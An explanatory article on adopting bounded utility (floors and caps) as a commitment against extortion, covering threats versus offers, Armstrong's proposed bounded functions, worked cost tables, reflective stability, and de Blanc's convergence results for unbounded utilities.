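# Adopting bounded utility as a commitment against extortion, and whether the bound would last

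## Threats, utility functions and bounds

Adopting bounded utility is a proposed way for an agent to protect itself from extortion. An agent here is anything that chooses among options according to what it values, such as a person, a state or an AI system. The agent changes its values in advance so that it counts no outcome as worse than some fixed level. A threat to do something worse than that then has no extra force. Armstrong proposed this for an AI system in *Change utility, reduce extortion*, with a bound so low that the system's utility would almost never reach it by accident. The idea draws on older work on threats in game theory and philosophy and on the theory of expected utility.

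### Threats, warnings and offers

In a threat, or extortion, one agent (the threatener) promises to make another (the target) worse off unless the target gives something up (the concession). Carrying out the threat would also make the threatener worse off. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

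If Bob pays, he keeps $9,000. If he refuses and Alice presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, both keep their $10,000. So once Bob has refused, pressing costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, and Bob may well doubt that she would do it. If she presses after a refusal with probability p, refusing leaves Bob with $10,000 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than $9,000 only if p is below 0.1. Above that, paying is better for him, at least if he considers only this encounter.

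The same reasoning gives the most Alice could ask for. A threat's leverage is the probability that the threatener carries it out if refused, multiplied by the loss the target would then suffer. The target loses nothing on average by conceding up to that amount. At p = 0.1, Alice's leverage is exactly the $1,000 she demands. If she were certain to press, it would be everything Bob has.

If Alice has bound herself to press her button unless Bob pays, she is gambling too. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he does not, so the threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance of payment is above one in three. Bob can try to deter her with a counterthreat. Baumann imagines that Bob has his own button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it after she presses hers, a failed threat costs Alice $2,500, and the chance of payment would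 have to exceed five in seven. This counterthreat increases the threatener's possible loss, whereas a bound on utility limits how large the target's loss can be.

According to Schelling (1980), someone who makes a threat declares that he will do what he would plainly prefer not to do if it came to that. In Schelling's terms, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and he needs some commitment to back it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to supply one: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear (or be) irrational. The distinction between threat and warning blurs if the threatener binds himself before telling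 the target. The threatening then lies in the act of binding, and the message truly reports what he will now do. Schelling granted that such a message is in effect a warning.

Offers are harder to separate from threats, because both make what happens next depend on compliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry compares a robber with a salesman. The robber will harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and the salesman will provide a holiday only if the customer pays. The two differ only when compared with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. Refusing the robber leaves the passer-by worse off than the baseline, in which she would have kept her valuables and gone unharmed. Refusing the salesman does not leave the customer worse off, because she would not have had a free holiday anyway. Kiener's *Coercion* uses this comparison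 to define a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off.

Payoffs alone do not determine the baseline. Baumann observes that Alice and Bob's situation has the payoff structure of bargaining over gains from trade, since both do better if Bob pays than if he refuses and she presses. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a discussion of the problem on the forum LessWrong, adds that the target can no longer have the baseline once the demand arrives, so it is unclear why a comparison with it should guide the target's choice. Yet an agent that ignored the baseline and refused every proposal with this payoff structure would also refuse ordinary trade. Part of the answer is that Bob's response affects who approaches him later, and he wants to attract sellers and deter threateners.

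The baseline can also be defined in more than one way. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens (the predictive baseline), but a threat compared with what morality requires (the moral baseline). Nozick classed it as a threat because the slave would prefer the moral baseline. The predictive baseline is the useful one for deterrence, though Nozick may well be right about whether the owner coerces the slave. This owner beats the slave regardless of how the slave responds to demands, so no change in the slave's responses would have removed the owner's reason for the beatings.

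A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* defines the predictive baseline more exactly, as what the other party would do if it did not regard the target as an agent that responds to incentives. A weakness raised in the same discussion is that a threatener could alter itself to enjoy doing the harm. It would then do harm by default, and its demand would pass for an offer to stop. The natural fix is to set the baseline before the alteration and ask whether the threatener would have altered itself if it had never expected to meet anyone who responds to incentives.

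### What utility numbers mean

Alice and Bob's case is easy to calculate because both count in dollars and value each one the same. Most losses do not come in dollars, and decision theorists handle them with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

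EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

According to the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The recommended act changes because the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst and best outcomes in the first version, but only a third of the way up in the second.

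A utility function represents only the relative positions of options, so only ratios of utility differences are meaningful. Suppose someone ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok below Cardiff as places for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the three can be assigned utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the preferences they represent.

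An agent cannot weaken a threat by dividing all its utilities by a hundred. The disutility of conceding shrinks by the same factor as the disutility of the threatened outcome, so the agent would make the same concessions as before. A bound has to shrink very large losses relative to small ones.

It also means that different agents' utilities have no common unit without further assumptions. One of Baumann's rules of thumb is that extortion works well only if carrying out the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener. This comparison is clear in dollars (20 to 1 in Alice's case), but it may have no definite answer between agents that value different things. Schelling denied that threats depend on such comparisons. A threat to do something dreadful to oneself can succeed if the target believes it. Leverage avoids the problem because it compares the target's possible loss with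 the target's own concession, and both are on the same scale.

### Floors and caps

A utility function is bounded above if no outcome's utility exceeds some fixed number, and bounded below if no outcome's utility falls below some fixed number. The upper limit is the cap and the lower limit is the floor. A function can have one without the other. Rescaling can move these limits but cannot create or remove them.

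A lower bound on utility is the obvious defence against threats of harm, but it is incomplete, as commenters on Armstrong's proposal pointed out. Without an upper bound, an agent's utility can keep rising, and the higher it gets, the more a threatener can make the agent lose. Only an agent with both bounds has a largest possible loss, which equals the difference between them.

A utility function can have diminishing returns without being bounded. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér considered a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes two remedies Cramér proposed.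 One was to cap the value of money, so that a sensible person values twenty million coins no more than ten million. The other was to let the value of money grow as its square root, which makes the game worth only about 2.9 coins. But the square root, though it grows ever more slowly, has no upper limit, so a game whose prizes grow fast enough would still have infinite expected utility.

A rational agent need not have bounded utility, so whether to adopt a bound is a real choice. The same encyclopedia entry gives an argument that the standard axioms of expected utility theory guarantee a bound. It relies on the continuity axiom, under which, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. That axiom rules out any single outcome of infinite utility, but it allows an endless series of finite outcomes worth −1, −10, −100 and so on. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational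 Policy* gives a more careful account, in which lotteries with infinite expected utility conflict with the axioms, so a theorist must either restrict which lotteries are allowed or bound the utility function. An agent with unbounded values can take the first route, so the lack of a floor does not by itself make its values incoherent.

A limit on resources differs from a bound on utility, which is part of the agent's values and doesn't change with the target's wealth or the threatener's power. Bob can lose no more than $10,000 because that is all he owns. If he earned another $90,000, Alice's button would threaten ten times as much, and nothing in his values would limit the loss. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed Cramér's game on similar grounds, since no bank has unlimited funds to pay the prizes. One reply is that the expectation is still infinite for a player who assigns any chance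 to the bank being able to pay. The same reasoning applies to threats. If a target's utility has no floor, a small chance that the threatener is immensely powerful can dominate the calculation, even when the target is fairly sure that the threatener is weak.

### Reflective stability

The floor stays in place as long as the agent leaves its values alone, but an agent that can install a floor can perhaps remove it. Self-modification means any change an agent makes to its own code, values or decision rule, including building a successor to act in its place. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice, it will build only successors that think as it does in that regard. His example is an agent that values only paperclips. It builds only successors that share its goal, because a successor with other goals would make fewer paperclips.

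Reflective consistency is weaker, because a reflectively consistent agent approves of a successor like itself but may also approve of different ones. A satisficer, for example, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. If the level is 5, it will accept as its successor another satisficer that can be expected to deliver 5. It will just as readily accept an expected utility maximizer that can be expected to deliver 8, because its standard doesn't require a successor to be a satisficer.

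An agent can be stable in one respect and not another. It might keep its floor through every rewrite of itself while changing its decision rule, or do the reverse. Stability is also not good in itself, as the paperclip agent shows. But a deterrent may need stability as well as consistency, because a threatener that expects the floor to disappear has less reason to respect it.

### A running example

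In this hypothetical example, an agent's original values, written U, give utility 0 to an ordinary year. A threatener can bring about an outcome worth −10, −100 or −1,000, depending on its powers. These figures describe what the agent would choose, so it is indifferent between a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000.

The threatener carries out a threat with probability 0.1 if the target refuses, and a threat arrives in any given year with probability 0.05. We also assume that the threatener demands all it can get and that the target pays.

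| Threatened outcome | Largest concession | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| −1,000 | 100 | 5 |

The middle column is the leverage, 0.1 times the threatened loss, and the last column is 0.05 times that. If U has no floor, then for any concession there is some outcome bad enough that threatening it would extract the concession. This assumes the probability stays at 0.1. Schelling thought a threat could be too large if its size made it hard to believe. If belief falls as fast as the threatened loss grows, leverage stops growing.

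Because the demand is set at the target's point of indifference, the target would lose as much on average by refusing once as by giving in, since 0.1 × 1,000 is also 100. The target can therefore gain by changing itself only if the threatener responds by demanding less or not making the threat. Schelling noted that if a target changes its own incentives before the threatener is committed, the threatener may give up the threat as fruitless.

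Three questions follow. Would an agent with values U, judging by U, replace them with adopted values V that have a floor or a cap? Would the bound last once the agent acts on V and can rewrite itself again? Would a refusal policy, which commits the agent never to concede but leaves its values unchanged, protect better against extortion?

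## The argument for adopting a bound to deter threats

An agent that maximizes expected utility normally has good reason to keep its utility function, because it judges any change by its current values. If those values are U, it should be reluctant to adopt values V that ignore part of what it cares about. The argument for adopting a bounded V is that threateners would then treat the agent so much better that the change has higher expected utility under U.

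### An exception to goal preservation

Omohundro gave a precedent for this in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, with three exceptions. The first is an agent with preferences about its own utility function. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is an agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so it does best by rewriting that function. The second is an agent that deletes part of its utility function to save storage because it never expects to need that part. The third, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts with other agents.

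*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes the 2008 passage on this third case. An agent that "wants to make its threats credible" may gain by changing its utility function and revealing the change to an opponent. It might add a term that favours revenge even when revenge sets back its other goals, and an opponent convinced of this may decide not to attack. This is a precedent for changing values to influence an opponent, though a preference for revenge works like Bob's counterthreat and not like a bound.

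In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) called the situations in which a system would want to change its utility function "rare and artificial". He added that others could induce a system to change its goals if the alternative were worse. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to escape destruction. The defeated system changes its values as a concession, whereas an agent that adopts a floor as a deterrent changes them before anyone has demanded anything.

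It may still seem odd that the agent has to change its values at all. If acting on V leads to better results by U, why not keep U and simply act that way? Miller and colleagues answer that changing the utility function is itself an act, with consequences of its own when other agents respond to it. The agent should adopt V if

EU_U(adopt V) > EU_U(keep U).

Both sides use the original values, and both include how other agents would react.

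In the running example, an agent with no floor faces a 0.1 chance of losing 1,000 if it refuses. It would rather pay 50 than refuse. It can announce beforehand that it will never pay more than 10, but once the threat arrives it will want to break its word. An agent with a floor at −100 really does prefer refusing to paying 50, because by its adopted values refusing costs only 10 on average. (A commitment to refuse might achieve the same without new values, if the agent could keep it.)

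Miller and colleagues add that such a change can usually benefit an agent only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can observe at least part of its utility function. An AI system that quickly became the most powerful agent in its surroundings would have little reason to adopt a floor, since nobody could threaten it with much.

### The premises

The argument for a floor has four premises and a conclusion:

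1. Threateners make threats because they expect to gain from them.
2. What a threatener threatens and demands depends on what it believes the target values.
3. If the target's utility has a floor, threatening something worse than the floor extracts no more than threatening the floor itself.
4. When nobody is making threats, outcomes below the floor are so rare that the floor hardly affects the target's choices.
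5. Therefore the agent does better, judged by U, if it adopts V.

Whether threateners act only for gain is an empirical question. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines extortion so that the target's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter, since otherwise the extortion has no point. But a threatener may gain in other ways. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions mafia members who win respect by carrying out threats and schoolchildren who win status by bullying. Baumann expects such signalling to hurt the threatener more often than it helps, though he is unsure. Where signalling does help, a floor offers less protection, because onlookers may judge the harm by their own values rather than the target's. A floor offers no protection against someone who simply wants to do harm.

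Against a threatener who does want the concession, a higher floor deters more. According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, extortion works well only if the threatener can gain a lot compared with what it can lose. Suppose the threatener loses 20 by carrying out a threat and gains as much from a concession as the target loses. It carries out one in ten refused threats, so it loses 2 on average when the target refuses. With no floor, it can demand 100, and the threat is worth making if the chance that the target concedes exceeds about 2%. A floor at −100 limits the demand to 10 and raises the required chance to about 17%. A floor at −10 limits the demand to 1 and raises the required chance to about 67%.

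Premise 2 is also empirical. Ellsberg treated the payoffs in blackmail as subjective estimates. Baumann similarly points out, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, that a threatener responds to what it believes about the target's utility function, so a floor it has not noticed does not deter it. Some threateners may know the target's values and still not take them into account. One that sends the same demand to thousands of targets has little reason to adjust it for the few that have floors.

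Premise 3 follows from premise 2 by arithmetic. If the threatener carries out a refused threat with probability 0.1, and the target's utility has a floor at −100, then threats of −100, −1,000 and −1,000,000 all have a leverage of 10. The floor does not weaken the threat of −100.

A floor reduces leverage most when the threat is immense but almost certainly empty, a case philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Miller and colleagues give Pascal's mugging as one reason an AI system might change its utility function. Suppose a stranger threatens a loss of 10^15, and the target thinks the chance that the stranger can and will inflict it is one in a trillion. With no floor, the leverage is 1,000, ten times that of the worst threat in the running example. With a floor at −100, it is one ten-billionth.

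A floor also needs no test for what counts as a threat, because it applies to every outcome below it, whatever the cause. For ordinary blackmail, Miller and colleagues suggest that the system assign itself a large disutility for giving in, but they concede that blackmail is hard to tell apart from hard bargaining or an ordinary sale. Because a floor applies regardless of cause, it also weakens the agent's motive to prevent natural disasters, so the argument needs premise 4. That premise is empirical, and whether it holds depends on where the floor is.

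### How Armstrong sets the floor

*Change utility, reduce extortion* describes a case in which designers have worked out that a friendly AI, meaning one that pursues what they really want, should maximize an unbounded utility function U. The designers, rather than the AI, adopt the bound, but they also judge that change by U, so the same reasoning applies. Armstrong offered the method as one of several "crude hacks" to limit the damage from extortion while the general problem remains unsolved.

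The designers first look for a level z that U would never fall below "naturally and realistically". Armstrong used "naturally" to mean that U would fall below z only if some AI lowered it on purpose, not through incompetence or indifference. He used "realistically" to mean that the designers are confident that chance won't take U that low and that no AI will exist that minimizes U for its own sake. They need to rule out such a minimizer separately because changing the target's values would not remove its motive.

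This standard puts z very low. An asteroid could wipe out humanity without anyone intending it, so human extinction would have to lie above z. Outcomes below z would almost never happen without an enemy. For instance, if U adds up the suffering of every individual, an AI that controlled part of the universe could repeat the same small harm until the total passed any given level.

Having chosen z, the designers replace U with

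V = max(U, z).

V equals U where U is above z, and equals z everywhere else. Armstrong claimed that this gives the threatener less leverage and that the threatener does less damage if it acts on its threat, because it has no reason to threaten anything below z.

The second benefit is less secure than the first. Suppose z is −100. By V, an outcome of −1,000 is then no worse for the agent than one of −100, so a threat of either extracts the same concession. If the worse outcome takes more resources to bring about, the threatener will choose the milder one. If both take the same resources, V gives the threatener no reason to stop at −100, and the agent still loses 1,000 by U if the threatener carries out the worse threat.

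Flatness also changes how the agent behaves below the floor. Armstrong correctly noted that it would still want to climb back above z, but it would go about this strangely. At −1,000 it would give up nothing for a certain improvement to −150, because both count as −100, but it would give up as much as 0.5 for a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching −50. Measured by U, the certain improvement is worth 850 and the gamble only 9.5.

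### The version that keeps the ordering

Armstrong's second function is meant for designers who dislike this flatness. It makes the agent prefer higher U to lower U even among very bad outcomes, but it puts the lowest utility of all at z − 1. A threatener would therefore aim for exactly that level and go no lower. He drew this function as a graph. With z = −100, one formula that fits his description leaves U unchanged down to −101 and then sets

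V = −101 + 1/(−100 − U) for U below −101.

| Original utility U | Flat version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| −99 | −99 | −99 |
| −100.5 | −100 | −100.5 |
| −101 | −100 | −101 |
| −102 | −100 | −100.5 |
| −200 | −100 | −100.99 |
| −1,000 | −100 | −100.999 |

Below −101, the agent ranks outcomes in the same order as U, preferring −102 to −200 and −200 to −1,000. But it prefers all of these to −101, so at −101 it gains adopted utility by making things worse. Its best move is a small one. Moving to −101.01 raises its adopted utility to about −100.01 and lowers U by only 0.01. If no small move is available, it will accept −1,000, even though this lowers U by a further 899. The distortion also affects outcomes slightly above −101, since the agent prefers −101.5 to −100.5.

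Armstrong admitted that the function is weird around z, but replied that the AI would not want to be there and would almost certainly not get there by accident. That is a fair answer for accidents, but it doesn't cover a threatener who carries out a threat. The function also gives threateners a reason to aim for z, where the agent's preferences go wrong.

The threatener's reason to choose the milder harm is also weak, at least with this formula. If the threatener carries out refused threats with probability 0.1, a threat of −101 has leverage of 10.1 and a threat of −1,000 has about 10.0999. Choosing the milder harm gains the threatener only 0.0001, so even a tiny saving from being less careful would outweigh it. The designers could strengthen the incentive by making the lowest point deeper. If −101 counted as −200 and everything worse still counted as about −101, a threat of −101 would have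 nearly twice the leverage of a threat of −1,000. But the target would then concede up to 20 instead of 10, and at −101 it would be far more eager to make things worse.

### Withheld gains

Neither function has an upper bound, and the exchange under Armstrong's post is mostly about that. One commenter argued that the threatener need not threaten terrible harm, since it could threaten to hold U down at some level. If U has no upper bound, losing unlimited gains could be as bad as suffering unlimited punishment, so the commenter suggested adding one. The reply was that the designers would like unlimited gains, and that bounding U would almost guarantee that they never got them.

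A cap is harder to justify than a floor. The agent loses little by adopting a floor if U would hardly ever fall below it anyway. There is no comparable place to put a cap, because the agent is trying to push U as high as it can. With a cap at 100, it would make no effort to turn a year worth 100 into one worth 5,000.

The commenter then suggested that a threatener facing a target with a floor could let the target prosper first and threaten to take everything away later. In the running example, when the agent is at 0, a floor at −100 reduces its largest concession from 100 to 10, or by 90%. At 5,000, an agent with no floor would lose 6,000 if a threat of −1,000 were carried out, so its largest concession is 600. With the floor, it would lose 5,100, so its largest concession is 510, a reduction of only 15%. The commenter granted that a prosperous agent might also be better able to resist.

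A target that foresaw this might hold its utility below the level at which it expects the threatener to strike, which the commenter compared to human loss aversion. The reply in the thread was that the agent need not change its values and should just not grow past that level until it is sure the threatener can't interfere. This is a good objection to a cap, because the agent can get the same protection from restraint and drop the restraint when the danger has passed. It is a poor objection to a floor, because restraint doesn't stop an agent at 0 from falling to −1,000.

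Restraint may not be worthwhile either. Suppose the agent with a floor at −100 can have years worth 5,000 or limit itself to years worth 200. If the chance of a threat is 0.05 each year, and the agent would concede up to 510 in the first case and 30 in the second, its average loss is at most 25.5 or 1.5 a year. Restraint lowers that maximum by 24 a year, but the agent gives up 4,800 a year to get it. At these rates it should choose the better years and concede to threats, even though the floor then leaves most of the threatener's leverage in place.

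### When a floor pays for itself

We have to compare the amounts before we can conclude from the premises that V is better by U. In the running example, outcomes of −10, −100 and −1,000 are moderate, severe and extreme harms. With no floor, the agent loses 5 a year to threats. A floor at −100 reduces this loss to 0.5, and a floor at −10 reduces it to 0.05.

The agent has to weigh this against the distortion loss, which is what it loses by U outside threat situations because it now acts on V. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.001 chance that a severe harm will become extreme unless the agent takes a precaution with almost no downside. An agent with no floor takes the precaution, but an agent with a floor at −100 doesn't, because it counts both outcomes as −100. If the extreme harm is 900 worse than the severe one by U, skipping the precaution loses the agent 0.001 × 900 = 0.9 a year in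 expectation.

With a floor at −10, the agent also stops caring whether a moderate harm gets worse. Suppose it now lets a moderate harm become severe with probability 0.002 and extreme with probability 0.002. The expected loss is 0.002 × 90 + 0.002 × 990 = 2.16 a year.

| Floor | Lost to threats | Distortion cost | Total yearly cost by U |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
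| −10 | 0.05 | 2.16 | 2.21 |

Either floor is better than none, but a floor at −100 is better than one at −10, because the tighter floor reduces concessions by another 0.45 but adds 1.26 in distortion. These figures assume that threateners see the floor, believe in it and don't punish the agent for adopting it. They also assume that threats arrive as often as before, which understates the floor's benefit if smaller concessions deter some threateners. If the floor at −100 stopped all threats, the total loss would fall from 1.4 to 0.9.

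The ranking depends heavily on how common threats are, because the distortion cost is the same in a year without any.

| Yearly chance of a threat | No floor | Floor at −100 | Floor at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.17 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.18 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.21 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2.9 | 2.36 |

If the yearly chance of a threat is below 0.01, the agent does best with no floor. Between 0.01 and 0.14 it should choose the floor at −100, and above 0.14 the floor at −10. (If threats became more common after the agent had adopted V, it would be V and no longer U that decided whether to tighten the floor.)

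The threshold of 0.01 follows from a simple rule. Let q be the yearly chance of a threat, p the chance that the threatener carries it out if refused, and d the yearly chance that the agent, because of the floor, lets a severe harm become extreme. The floor at −100 prevents q × p × 900 in concessions and causes d × 900 in distortion. The 900 cancels, so the floor is worth having if q × p exceeds d. In the example, q × p is 0.005 and d is 0.001.

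Making the extreme harm a thousand times worse would therefore not change whether the floor is worthwhile, as long as both threats and natural events can lead to that harm, but it would make a mistaken estimate more harmful. If the agent believed that d was 0.001 and it was really 0.006, the agent would lose a total of 5.9 a year with the floor, more than without it. Probabilities this small are hard to estimate, and even harder if the agent's prospects are heavy-tailed, with rare outcomes so extreme that they dominate the average.

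Armstrong's rule for choosing z avoids most of this risk by requiring d to be almost zero. But it rules out a floor at −100 here, because extreme harms sometimes happen without a threatener. The floor would have to be at −1,000 or lower, which would not reduce losses to a threatener who can do no worse than −1,000. Suppose instead that the threatener could bring about −100,000, which never happens naturally. With no floor, the agent would lose 500 a year to threats, and a floor at −1,000 would reduce this to 5 with no distortion. A floor as low as Armstrong recommends therefore protects against threats of catastrophes that never happen naturally, but leaves more ordinary extortion as profitable as before.

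A floor that took effect only under threat might allow a higher level without the distortion. Baumann suggests a similar dormant change for surrogate goals, which are otherwise unimportant goals that an agent adds to its values so that threateners will target them. A dormant floor would leave the agent free to guard against asteroids and other accidents as U recommends. Unlike an ordinary floor, it would require the agent to reliably recognize threats and distinguish them from trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

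## What an agent with unbounded values would give up

In the running example, a floor at −100 reduced the yearly loss from 5 to 1.4, but those figures left out every outcome worse than −1,000. An agent with unbounded values has to include those outcomes, because it must consider what it would give up by adopting a bound across every outcome it thinks possible, however unlikely. It would give up different things with a cap than with a floor.

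### What a cap costs

An agent with a cap at B makes no effort to raise U above B. Judged by U, it therefore loses whatever expected value above B such efforts would have gained. Suppose it could take up a project that has a 1 in 10^12 chance of an outcome worth 10^20 and otherwise changes nothing. Judged by U, the project is worth 10^20 / 10^12 = 10^8. With a cap at 100, the outcome counts as 100 and the project is worth 10^−10, so the agent would not give up even a millionth of a unit for it.

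Deterrence can hardly make up for a loss of that size. Suppose, as before, that an agent faces a threat with probability 0.05 each year and that the threatener carries out one in ten refused threats. If the agent's utility is normally 5,000 and cannot fall below −100, its expected loss to threats is at most 0.05 × 0.1 × 5,100 = 25.5 a year. A cap at 100 would reduce its largest possible loss from 5,100 to 200, and its expected loss to at most 1 a year. At a saving of 24.5 a year, it would take about four million years to recover the value of one forgone project.

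A softer cap doesn't help. Suppose the agent's utility is V = 100U / (100 + U) for positive U, which always rises with U but never reaches 100. The agent ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as it would under U, but it still values the project at only about 10^−10.

Whether a higher cap helps depends on how quickly the agent thinks extreme outcomes become improbable. The expected value above B is

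∫ P(U > x) dx, taken from B to infinity.

If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x², the integral equals 1/B, which is 0.01 for a cap at 100 and less for higher caps. If the chance falls only as 1/x, the integral is infinite however high B is.

An agent also gives up a lot by using a cap to defend against threats to its gains. A threatener that would destroy a gain of G with probability p can extract at most p × G from an agent without a cap. A capped agent avoids conceding this by no longer valuing the part of G above B. It would lose less by conceding, unless such threats came so often that the concessions added up to the gain itself.

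### What a floor costs

A floor makes an agent careless about terrible outcomes, a drawback that is easy to overlook because no agent aims for them. With a floor at −100, an agent at 0 would accept a coin toss between gaining 101 and falling to −1,000,000, because it counts the loss as only 100. The toss lowers expected U by about 500,000. The same agent would give up almost nothing to remove a 1 in 10^12 chance of a natural disaster worth −10^20, though removing it would raise expected U by 10^8. Even a floor as low as Armstrong's, which only a deliberate enemy should be able to breach, may have this drawback, since the expected loss from a disaster can matter even when its probability is negligible.

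Expected losses from threats grow in the same way, as in Pascal's mugging. If a stranger has a 1 in 10^12 chance of being able and willing to inflict −10^20, their leverage is 10^8, and the floor would remove nearly all of it. So remote outcomes can be a reason for a floor as well as against one. Whether the floor is worth adopting depends on whether threats or neglected accidents account for more of the expected loss far below it.

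In the next table, the second column gives the yearly chance of a threat multiplied by the chance that the threatener carries it out if refused. The third column gives the yearly chance that the agent, because of its floor, lets the same harm happen by accident. The figures are invented.

| Harm | Threats | Neglected accidents | Net yearly gain from the floor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
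| −10^20 | 3 × 10^−12 | 1 × 10^−12 | 2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |
| −10^30 | 1 × 10^−21 | 4 × 10^−21 | −3 × 10^9 | −2.8 × 10^9 |
| −10^40 | 6 × 10^−30 | 1 × 10^−30 | 5 × 10^10 | 4.7 × 10^10 |

An agent that considered only the first row would adopt the floor. If it also considered the second, it would reject the floor, and if it then added the third, it would adopt the floor again. Nobody can estimate a probability of 10^−30 to within a factor of six, yet an error of that size here would outweigh everything in the rows above. Considering even more remote harms will settle whether to adopt the floor only if their contributions eventually shrink.

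### When the comparison has no answer

If utility is unbounded, the amounts that less and less likely outcomes add to expected utility may never shrink. An example is Cramer's coin-tossing game, the St. Petersburg lottery, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on paid in utility. Each prize is twice as large as the last and half as likely, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

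*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that treating the lottery as worth an infinite amount doesn't help, because no outcome is worth exactly as much as the lottery. The lottery is better than any finite sum, since a version that stops after n tosses is already worth n. But it is worse than any outcome that is better than every finite sum, since the lottery is sure to pay a finite sum.

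Some comparisons are still easy. Goodsell (2023) points out in *Unbounded Utility* that adding 1 to every prize clearly improves the lottery, even though both versions have infinite expected utility. Comparisons are harder if the prizes are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, because the running total of expected utility alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

An option with any chance of leading to the first lottery, however small, also has infinite expected utility unless something equally extreme offsets it. Paul Christiano suggests in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that realistic agents who think unbounded utilities are possible should allow for such a chance whatever they do. Both sides of the test for adopting V, EU_U(adopt V) > EU_U(keep U), would then be infinite. The agent could instead try to compare the two options possibility by possibility and add up the differences.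 But a bound changes the agent's behaviour mainly where the stakes are extreme, so that sum may diverge too.

Peter de Blanc proved that for a broad class of agents this problem is unavoidable. The first result, in de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, concerns an agent that faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering another. The result assumes that:

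- the agent gives positive probability to every computable function (one that some program can calculate) that fits what it has seen;
- these probabilities never fall below some positive limit that a program can also calculate;
- utility depends on the output, and its absolute size is at least that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, no untried input has a convergent expected utility. So for computable utility functions, expected utility converges if and only if the function is bounded.

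In the proof, the probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate as the agent goes down a list of all programs, but the largest output found so far repeatedly overtakes every computable function. Probability times utility therefore has an absolute value of at least 1 for infinitely many hypotheses, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

The second result, in de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and that chooses among whole policies. It makes similar assumptions about the probabilities of computable environments. It also assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions, and that a program can find perceptions that guarantee utility beyond any given level. Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined if utility is unbounded above, minus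 infinity or undefined if it is unbounded below, and undefined if it is unbounded in both directions.

"Every policy" includes adopting V and acting on it, so an agent of this kind can't use U to compare that policy with keeping U. A floor alone wouldn't fix its calculations either, because if V has a floor but no cap, and meets the other assumptions, every policy has an expected V of plus infinity. Expected V is guaranteed to converge only if V has both a floor and a cap, and a cap is the bound that the agent, judging by U, has most reason to avoid.

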